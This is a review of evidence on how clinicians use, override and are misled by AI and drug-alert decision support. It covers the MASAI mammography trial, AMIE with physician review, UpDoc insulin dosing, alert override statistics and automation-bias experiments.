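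Real systems also withhold many more correct answers. In the emergency admissions described earlier, about 76% of the diagnoses that Decision2Care flagged for review were right, compared with 10% of the scores withheld here. A threshold like that would deprive clinicians of a lot of good advice, in addition to any effect of the message itself.

Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other knew that the AI advised selectively, and it stayed silent on randomly chosen decisions. The advice was equally good in both groups. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when it was selective, apparently because they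 had less of it to weigh against their own judgment. Participants who didn't consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less. The participants were not clinicians, but if the pattern holds in hospitals, a system that abstains could make senior doctors more receptive to its advice and junior doctors less receptive.

### Mammograms: one reader or two

In the survey, clinicians made every decision and the software controlled only what they saw. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) contrasts this approach with learning to defer, which determines whether the software or the clinician makes the decision. A third approach, allocating reviewers' time, has the best clinical evidence.

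European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this standard reading or to one in which software decided how many radiologists would read each scan. As Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and only the 7.2% that scored 10 went to two.

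The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the scan before turning the marks on. The riskiest 1% of scans had an extra flag, and the radiologists were told to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could also take difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

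*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the trial's primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| Result | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
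| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with the software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because radiologists read real patients' scans and knew what the software had indicated.

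The result for interval cancers is more modest. The trial met its aim of showing that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher than the standard rate. But the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so they do not show a reduction. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the standard method would have found in a later round. Others may never have harmed the patient, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues point out that both groups had the same number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

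It is also unclear which part of the design helped. The software chose the number of readers, showed them a score and marked suspicious areas, and the trial compared the whole package with standard reading. The score and marks probably helped radiologists find the extra cancers, while the routing reduced their workload. The routing alone is unlikely to explain the extra cancers, since most scans had fewer readers than usual.

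The researchers hoped the score would make radiologists more cautious about recalling women with low scores and lead them to look harder at scans with high ones. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest 1%, so they evidently still examined the scans for themselves rather than automatically accepting the software's judgment.

Practice with the software may also have helped. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the gain in detection was about 20%. In the full trial, it was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software, though chance could also explain the difference.

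Routing by risk score can leave some cancers with only one reader, and better software may not fix this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial model on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the rest would have had one reader. Some of those cancers may not have been visible yet, but a second reader might have caught others.

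MASAI also handled software failures sensibly. The software produced no score for 368 scans, and these went to standard double reading. Treating a missing score as a low one would have sent them to a single reader.

### AI takes the history and a physician reviews the plan

Software can also hand a case to a clinician after doing most of the work. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with guardrailed AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text message. It asks about symptoms and medical history but must not give the patient a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second program checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it.

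After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reviews both alongside the full transcript. She can edit the note and the message, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis until the physician has decided.

The researchers used 60 invented scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians had more than five years of experience and did not know whether a person or the software had conducted each interview.

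Reviewers accepted the system's draft message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They accepted drafts from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the same rate, and drafts from the early-career physicians in 80% of scenarios. An automated rater judged the system's leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% and 53.3% for the two human groups. The human groups were at a disadvantage because clinicians do not normally interview patients by text while withholding their diagnosis, and these clinicians had not been trained to do so.

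A high acceptance rate does not show that the review worked. Independent physicians considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of the system's scenarios, and they usually objected to how the reviewer had edited the notes. Edits made the diagnoses worse in 21.7% of scenarios and better in only 6.7%. However, reviewers reliably corrected invented or mistaken details, which could matter a great deal. In one interview, the system missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered gallbladder inflammation less likely. A reviewer could find such an error only by checking the transcript.

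Review took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text, but the consultation times came from an earlier study, so the saving is approximate. Reviewers found the work mentally demanding, partly because the system's notes were long. In interviews afterwards, they said they had too few ways to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care. A physician with one unanswered question may have to choose between approving a message she doubts and ordering a new consultation.

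### Insulin doses within a clinician's limits

UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin at home, reverses the order by having the clinician decide first. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting dose, the maximum dose, the blood glucose targets and the rule for changing the dose. The clinician also specifies what should happen if the patient's glucose is too high or too low. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software uses the clinician's rule to calculate the next dose.

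The FDA granted clearance on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *K253281* (2025). The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) reports that the company announced it the following June as the first clearance for medical software with a language model that talks to patients. The language model does not appear to choose the dose. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, the regulatory consultancy Innolitics describes a conversational layer around a fixed calculation. The FDA's summary requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic in future updates, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

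This narrow kind of autonomy avoids one problem with confidence thresholds. The software does not need to estimate its confidence, because a clinician chose the numerical limits for this patient. The limits protect the patient only if the inputs are right. A patient who misreads her glucose meter could receive a dose that is within the limits but wrong for her.

The FDA's clearance of UpDoc is weak evidence about its effect on patients' health. The agency judged UpDoc substantially equivalent to an existing insulin device, and the clearance summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company submitted software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a physician's opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, says that UpDoc may withhold advice or tell patients to seek help. How quickly a clinician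 responds in those cases may matter as much as the software's calculation.

### Designing the handover

MASAI is the only one of these examples with a measured benefit in real patient care. The AMIE results come from tests with actors, and UpDoc's clearance did not depend on patient outcomes. The four examples also differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove why the survey went badly, though it does suggest possible reasons.

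The first possible explanation for the missed treatments in the survey is the message clinicians saw. Radiologists in MASAI saw a score and, for riskier scans, the suspicious areas. AMIE's reviewers had the transcript and a proposed plan. Clinicians in the survey saw only that the model had deferred, with no reason. An earlier experiment by Bondi, Koster and colleagues, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), found that people judging wildlife images did significantly better when they were told that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. The survey's message was similar, so leaving out the model's answer probably did not cause the missed treatments.

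A more likely cause is that the software handed over only part of each case. Jabbour and colleagues note that participants in the wildlife experiment saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. In the survey, a clinician might see a high score for heart failure next to a deferral on pneumonia, and then treat the heart failure and forget the pneumonia. MASAI's radiologists were responsible for the whole scan, and AMIE's reviewers for the whole diagnosis and plan. UpDoc also divides the work, but the clinician sets the division herself and it stays the same every day, whereas in the survey it changed from one patient to the next.

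Time is a less convincing explanation for the survey's results, because clinicians worked at their own pace, but it matters for deployment. In MASAI, radiologists had time to give the riskiest scans a second reading because they gave the others only one. A hospital that adds deferred cases to a doctor's normal workload without removing other work should not expect similar results.

The pneumonia patient's case calls for a partial handover, in which the software calculates the doses and the doctor chooses the antibiotic. If the screen shows only "the model defers to you", a busy doctor might take this to mean that no antibiotic is needed. Along with the conflicting allergy evidence and the question to ask her, a better message would include:

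- **The open decision:** she needs an antibiotic, and the software has not chosen one.
- **The doses:** one for every suitable antibiotic, including the penicillins. If the list left these out, the doctor might assume that the software had ruled them out.
- **The person responsible:** who must decide, by when, and who receives the case if that person does not respond. A review several hours later may be acceptable for a routine text consultation, but not for her first dose.

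It is harder to say whether the message should also show which drug the software rates highest. The wildlife experiment is evidence for leaving it out. A compromise is to use MASAI's order, in which the doctor makes her own choice first and then opens the software's estimate. This takes a little longer, so it may be best kept for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

A hospital can test these choices before using them on patients. It could give its own doctors past cases, randomly vary the wording and how much of each case the software hands over, and include a group that never uses the software. It should count missed and unnecessary treatments separately, because overall accuracy can return to normal while doctors still miss more treatments patients need.

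## How often do clinicians override alerts, and how often are they right?

Few studies have measured what clinicians do with deferred cases, but researchers have counted clinicians' responses to drug alerts for more than 20 years. One of the largest counts, though now dated, is *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and Seger, 2014), which covers 157,483 alerts from the outpatient practices of a Boston hospital group between 2009 and 2011. Prescribers overrode 82,889 of them (53%). Reviewers checked 600 of the overrides against patients' records and judged about half appropriate.

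These averages hide large differences between types of alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, list the Boston results by type:

| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital or insurer prefers another drug | 85% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
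| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but reviewers agreed with most of the allergy overrides and few of the kidney ones. As the Alabama data showed, the patient's record often contradicts an allergy alert.

The override rate was higher among inpatients. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) found that prescribers at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode almost three-quarters of medication alerts. They judged 40% of the overrides inappropriate.

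### Where "49% to 96%" comes from

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers on several kinds of drug safety alerts and reported that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them. Articles about alerts often repeat this range. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (Ye and Bronstein, 2025) gives it as the range for drug-interaction alerts, although the review was not limited to those.

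The full table, which van der Sijs reprinted in a thesis, shows that the 49% is for allergy alerts in a five-year study at one institution, where override rates ranged from 49% to 73% for definite allergies and from 54% to 80% for possible ones. The 96% is for medium-severity interaction alerts in another study. Rates for interaction alerts alone ranged from 35% to 96%, but the 35% is probably too low because that study counted some interactions in a separate category.

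There is little sign of improvement since then. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that prescribers at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts for inpatients.

### Painkillers and genetic tests

A more specific alert had a lower override rate. Some variants of the gene CYP2C9 slow the breakdown of ibuprofen and similar painkillers, which increases the risk of side effects. Sanford Health, a US health system, shows an alert when a clinician prescribes one of these drugs to a patient whose genetic test found such a variant. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) reports that prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts (37%) between May 2020 and December 2024.

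The override rate was 4% in emergency departments, 14% for inpatients, 31% in orthopaedics, 52% in family and internal medicine, and 57% in rheumatology. Some of this variation is probably due to patients' earlier prescriptions. Prescribers overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken one of these drugs before and 4% for those who had not, and a rheumatologist is likely to see many people who already take them. Primary care doctors still overrode more alerts than other prescribers after the researchers adjusted for earlier prescriptions.

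Nobody reviewed whether these overrides were appropriate, and "accepted" had a broad meaning. The alert removed the painkiller by default, and clinicians most often left it out and ordered nothing else. Ordering an opioid also counted as acceptance, although opioids have serious risks of their own.

### Reminders, warnings and blocks

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, measured interception, which is the share of flagged prescriptions that the hospital did not issue. The study covered 123,914 flagged outpatient and emergency prescriptions from 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The software has three levels of alert:

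| Level | What the doctor must do | Prescriptions flagged | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The rules for each alert level would produce most of this pattern whether or not the alerts were good. Doctors must revise a blocked prescription before issuing it, so the 97% shows that the block works, but not that doctors agreed with it or that it helped patients.

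The overall interception rate was 33%, and it depended heavily on one rule. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dose rule for a nasal spray in children aged 3 to 11. Before the change, the software flagged two to four prescriptions a month for the spray's dose, and in May it flagged 3,022. The overall interception rate rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. The spray accounted for 37% of interceptions over the year, so a hospital with the same doctors but different rules could have a very different rate.

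### How reviewers judge an override

Reviewers usually agree on criteria for each type of alert and then read the patient's record to see whether the override meets them. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Boston group did this for kidney alerts. Reviewers first looked at six months of kidney results to see whether the patient's kidney function had declined. They then searched the record for evidence to support the prescriber's stated reason and checked whether the prescriber had monitored the patient's response or tried a substitute. Before the main review, six clinicians revised these criteria until they agreed on more than 90% of 50 trial cases.

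Reviewers judged 85 of 289 overrides (29%) appropriate. In most of these, the patient's kidney function had dropped only temporarily or was close to the cut-off for the alert.

Reviewers within a study tend to agree closely, partly because they use shared criteria. Poly and colleagues report kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement. Another team might still reach a different verdict. Cho's team judged 29% of kidney overrides appropriate, while Nanji's team judged 12% appropriate in its 2014 study, although the two teams shared several members and studied the same hospital group in the same years. Sampling may explain some of the gap, because Cho's team included only prescribers with more than 20 kidney alerts. Poly and colleagues also list two intensive-care studies from 2016 whose reviewers judged 0% and 82% of interaction overrides appropriate. Doctors' behaviour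 is unlikely to have differed that much, so the criteria probably differed too.

In Shanghai, if a doctor disputed a warning while a pharmacist was online, the software sent the prescription and the doctor's reason to the pharmacist for review before the drug was dispensed. Pharmacists approved 868 of the 1,089 prescriptions they ruled on (80%). But they had only 30 seconds to respond before the software issued the prescription anyway, too little time to read much of a patient's record.

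An inappropriate override often causes no harm, and side effects may follow even when the override was appropriate. In three of the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed in 2006, adverse events followed between 2.3% and 6% of overrides. Two also assessed whether the events were preventable. One found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none.

### What override reasons reveal

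Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, gathered clinicians' reasons for overrides from 30 articles and from several health systems and software companies. Their report for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, sorts them into six groups:

- The alert does not apply to the patient, for example because she has already taken the drug without trouble.
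- It appeared in the wrong context, such as before the doctor had seen the patient.
- The clinician disagrees with the evidence behind it.
- The clinician is concerned about how following it would affect the patient's health.
- It conflicts with the patient's preferences or values.
- Following it is impractical, for example because of the cost.

These groups can help a hospital decide what to change. If most doctors say they have not seen the patient yet, the alert should appear later in the visit. But the taxonomy covers only the reasons people give. If a doctor reports that a recommended drug is unsafe for the patient, the hospital still has to investigate why the software missed this. The common entry "Patient declined" also leaves out what the patient objected to.

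Clinicians' reasons for overriding an alert can change how a high override rate should be interpreted. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert advising primary care doctors to start a drug or change its dose for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert appeared as soon as doctors opened the chart, and they had to respond before continuing.

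Doctors overrode 60% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed another 15%. The most common reasons were that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, which are reasons to wait rather than to reject the advice. Some written comments were about timing. One doctor asked the hospital to "ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (BPA is the record system's name for this kind of alert).

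The alert nevertheless changed treatment. In a trial that randomly assigned doctors to see the alerts or not, those who saw them placed orders in line with the recommendations in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% for the others, and their patients' blood pressure improved significantly more. Some doctors apparently closed the alert and acted on its advice later in the visit, so judging the alert by its override rate alone would have made it look like a failure.

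Stated reasons can also make a poor decision look better than it was. In the review by Cho and colleagues, clinicians gave the patient's past tolerance of the drug as the reason for 180 of 250 overrides, but reviewers judged only 58 of those 180 appropriate. Past tolerance is weak evidence of safety if the patient's kidney function has worsened since.

*Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and Ko, 2007) found that 53% of providers gave no clinical justification. Requiring one may not help much, because a busy doctor has little incentive to write a careful reason if almost any reason is enough. The Shanghai hospital issued 97% of the flagged prescriptions for which doctors had documented a reason.

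### Two clinicians with the same override rate

Suppose two clinicians each receive the same 1,000 alerts. Only 50 are warranted, meaning that the clinician should change the order. Both clinicians override 900 alerts, but they choose different ones:

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 900 | 900 |
| Warranted alerts overridden | 0 | 45 |
| Unwarranted alerts overridden | 900 | 855 |
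| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 100% | 95% |
| Warranted alerts followed | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

Clinicians A and B both overrode 90% of their alerts, but A caught every real problem and B missed nine out of ten. B did no better than someone who overrode 90% of the alerts at random, who would also dismiss about 45 of the 50 warranted ones.

The share of overrides that were appropriate is not much more informative. Clinician B's 95% is high only because nearly all the alerts were unwarranted. The most important figure is the share of warranted alerts that each clinician followed. To calculate it, a hospital has to review accepted alerts as well as overrides, which the Boston reviews did not do. Reviewing accepted alerts would also show how often clinicians changed orders unnecessarily, which Clinician A did 50 times and Clinician B did 95 times.

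The figure of 50 warranted alerts is invented but plausible. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a review of 382 overridden and accepted medication alerts from 2019 and 2020. Only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts may be higher among all alerts.

An override rate is more useful when most alerts are warranted. In the study by Cho and colleagues, the 25 prescribers who overrode kidney alerts most often dismissed 95% of them, while other prescribers who received many kidney alerts dismissed 79%. Reviewers judged similar shares of the two groups' overrides appropriate (28% and 32%, respectively). If the reviewed samples were typical, the frequent overriders made about 68 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts and the others made about 54.

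If the pneumonia patient's doctor orders a standard dose of amoxicillin, the software may show a doubtful allergy alert and an important kidney alert together. Overriding the allergy alert may be right once the doctor has asked the patient about the reaction. But if the doctor dismisses both alerts out of habit, the patient may receive too high a dose for her kidneys.

### Showing fewer alerts

Hospitals often try to reduce alert fatigue by showing fewer alerts, but the evidence that alert volume causes overrides is mixed. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a British study, based partly on nurses' own reports, in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and had higher override rates than those who received fewer than 10. In their 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues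 found no relationship between how often alerts appeared and how often clinicians overrode them, although they had few studies to compare.

Hospitals can't simply turn off the alerts that doctors override most. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists which interaction alerts their hospital could safely remove. Physicians differed in what they knew about the drugs, and routine monitoring varied across the hospital. An alert that is redundant for a cardiologist could therefore be useful to a surgeon.

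Replacing an alert system may work better than removing some of its alerts. MedAware, a commercial machine-learning system, looks for problems such as unusual doses and drugs that do not match the patient's diagnosis. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, MedAware produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the older rule-based system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes in prescriptions.

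The last figure is presumably a rate per alert. If so, the total number of changes fell by roughly 90%, because eight times the rate on a hundredth of the alerts gives about 8% of the original number. The hospital would need to check whether the lost changes were trivial. MedAware also finds problems that other systems miss. In a study at two medical centres in Boston, the existing software would not have produced 68% of MedAware's alerts, and reviewers judged about 80% of a random sample clinically valid.

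### Tiers of severity

Another remedy is to reserve the most insistent alerts for the greatest dangers. Severity labels alone have had mixed results. In one study that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed in 2006, prescribers overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts and 53% of less serious ones. In another, they overrode 89% of the most severe interaction alerts and 85% of the least severe.

Requiring a response has more effect, as the Shanghai figures show. But that hospital used different levels for different prescribing problems, so the comparison can't show how doctors would have responded to the same problem at another level. Blocks can also harm patients by keeping them from getting a drug they need if the underlying rule is wrong.

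Making it easy to accept an alert has risks as well. The blood pressure alert came with an order already selected, and Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor appeared to have ordered a drug by mistake. One patient noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, on her medication list and told her doctor she had never taken it.

### Filtering by patient context

A filter hides an alert when something in the patient's record suggests that it is unnecessary. Massmann and colleagues suggest that Sanford's painkiller alerts could take account of recent prescriptions. In their data, acceptance changed most sharply when the last prescription was about 409 days old. Their figures allow a rough estimate of what two possible filters would have done:

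| Filter | Alerts shown | Share overridden | Accepted alerts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,361 | 37% | 0 |
| Hide if the patient had one of these drugs in the past 409 days | About 1,410 | 12% | About 240 |
| Hide if the patient ever had one of these drugs | 949 | 4% | 567 |

The second filter gives the lowest override rate, but it would have hidden 38% of the alerts that prescribers accepted. The 409-day filter would have hidden fewer of them, though another hospital would need to test the cut-off on its own patients.

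Either filter could also hide warnings from the people who most need them. The risk of serious side effects from these painkillers, such as stomach bleeding, rises with long use at high doses, so years of ibuprofen without trouble do not rule out a future bleed. Filtering by past tolerance suits penicillin allergy alerts much better, because an uneventful course of amoxicillin is good evidence against the allergy.

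*Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) describes HELIOT, a prototype that combines written descriptions of past reactions, earlier tolerance and the ingredients of each product. It did better than conventional allergy rules, but the test used synthetic patients, so it could not measure how doctors would respond.

### Predicting which alerts clinicians will override

Some models learn how individual prescribers respond to alerts and hide those that each prescriber is likely to override. According to the 2026 review that cites the nursing study, this has been feasible at single sites. That is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere or make patients safer.

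The main objection is that such a model learns clinicians' mistakes along with their sound decisions. A model trained on clinician A's responses would learn to hide 900 unwarranted alerts. One trained on clinician B's would also hide 900, but 45 of them would be warranted. Both models could predict their clinician's overrides perfectly, so their accuracy would not show which one was dangerous. Prescribers overrode 78% of the Boston kidney alerts, so a model trained on their responses might learn to hide most of those alerts, even though reviewers considered most of the overrides inappropriate.

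Hiding an alert that a doctor would have ignored anyway is only sometimes harmless. In the blood pressure trial, the alerts improved treatment even though doctors overrode most of them. A model that learned from those overrides would have classed the alerts as useless and hidden them.

It is safer to train a model on whether prescriptions are actually wrong. MedGuard, for example, looks for drugs that do not match the patient's recorded diagnoses. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that MedGuard flagged 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions and that doctors accepted 57% of the alerts. But the study had no comparison group, and doctors responded to some of the accepted alerts only by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which may not have changed the patient's treatment.

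If a hospital uses a model to hide alerts it predicts doctors will override, pharmacists could check a random sample of the hidden alerts without knowing how the doctor would have responded. In a sample of 100, they would find about five warranted alerts if the model was trained on clinician B's responses, and none if it was trained on clinician A's.

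## Do clinicians notice when an AI recommendation is wrong?

In experiments, clinicians often fail to notice when AI advice is wrong, though how often varies a lot with their experience and with how easily they can check the advice. Researchers usually test this by giving clinicians cases with known answers and deliberately making some of the advice wrong.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. With each scan, they saw a suggested rating from a simulated system that they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

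| Radiologists' experience | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not include the radiologists' accuracy without AI advice, so part of each drop comes from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. Still, it is hard to believe that inexperienced radiologists would have rated only a fifth of these scans correctly on their own.

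Other studies did compare wrong advice with no advice. In the 2025 survey on deferral described earlier, clinicians made worse treatment decisions with mostly wrong scores than with no software. In a similar survey that the same team published in JAMA in 2023, clinicians from 13 US states assessed nine written cases of hospital patients with breathing problems. Systematically biased AI made their diagnoses less accurate, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were also less accurate with wrong advice than with none. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this figure presumably refers to odds rather than probability.

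### Physicians with training in AI

These experiments mostly used scores or categories, whereas a language model gives its advice in fluent prose. Doctors who have learned about its weaknesses might read that advice more critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested this. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write requests to them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

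Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o available for each. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately added errors to three of the six. Using the recommendations was optional, and all physicians could also use conventional references. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

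The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (plausible range about 8 to 20). That difference is averaged over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the other three were unaffected, scores on the flawed cases fell by about 28 points.

The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so it again compares bad advice only with good advice. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled physicians, six more than the results cover, a noticeable gap in such a small trial.

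### Antibiotic decisions that mostly did not change

Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, found much less over-reliance. They recruited 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals and gave them 12 written cases of patients receiving antibiotics through a drip. The clinicians had to decide whether each patient could switch to tablets. For some cases, they saw an AI system's recommendation as well as the usual information.

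Most decisions about switching patients from an antibiotic drip to tablets were similar with and without the AI, and clinicians often ignored its advice when it was wrong. The clearest difference was in a case where the AI recommended keeping the patient on the drip. According to HealthManagement.org's *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions*, most clinicians without the AI chose tablets for this patient, while most with it did not. The AI's recommendation matched what the patient's own doctors had done.

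The study is weaker evidence against automation bias than it may seem. If the two groups were about equal, roughly 21 clinicians saw the advice for each case and 21 did not. Where opinion was evenly divided, a difference of less than about 30 percentage points would not have been statistically significant. Wrong advice could therefore have misled several clinicians per case without the researchers detecting it. Clinicians' own impressions don't settle the matter either. Half disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions, but over all 12 cases the advice made clinicians less likely to choose tablets.

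### Why did the studies get different results?

The most plausible reason is that the British clinicians could easily check the advice. They had the patient's data, a national checklist for this exact decision, and a second recommendation from a program that followed the guideline. A radiologist who doubts a suggested rating can only look at the scan again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

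Experience probably contributed, since 26 of the 42 clinicians were consultants, the most senior grade of British hospital doctor, and 14 specialised in infectious diseases. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that a higher level of training reduced the odds of automation bias by about 90%, but the small sample makes the size of that effect very uncertain.

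Clinicians may also be less likely to resist a wrong recommendation to continue the drip than a wrong recommendation to stop it. In interviews, Bolton's participants described a cautious prescribing culture. *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, an account from CAMO-Net, the research network behind the study, links this culture to their readiness to follow advice against switching.

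Of these factors, designers can most directly change how easy a recommendation is to check. Suppose the software calculates the pneumonia patient's antibiotic dose from last week's kidney result. If the screen shows only the dose and a sentence saying that it suits the patient's kidney function, the doctor has to open the laboratory results to find the mistake. Showing the kidney result and its date beside the dose would let the doctor see within seconds that it is a week old.

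### Rejecting or ignoring good advice

Clinicians can also wrongly reject advice or never look at it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) documents this in unusual detail, in a later trial of the Kenyan system described earlier. The trial used a new version that analysed each visit automatically, so clinicians no longer had to press a button. The system showed a red alert when the language model classified something in the notes as incorrect or harmful.

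An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 cases.

Over-reliance cannot explain most of the other 716 unjustified responses. Even if every piece of neutral or unsafe advice led to an unjustified response, at least 634 of them concerned advice that the panel had rated as sound. In these cases, clinicians probably usually did part of what the model suggested but left out something the panel thought necessary. The panel may have been too strict, since it judged from the records and the clinician had seen the patient. A busy clinic may also lack the time or tests to do everything the model suggests.

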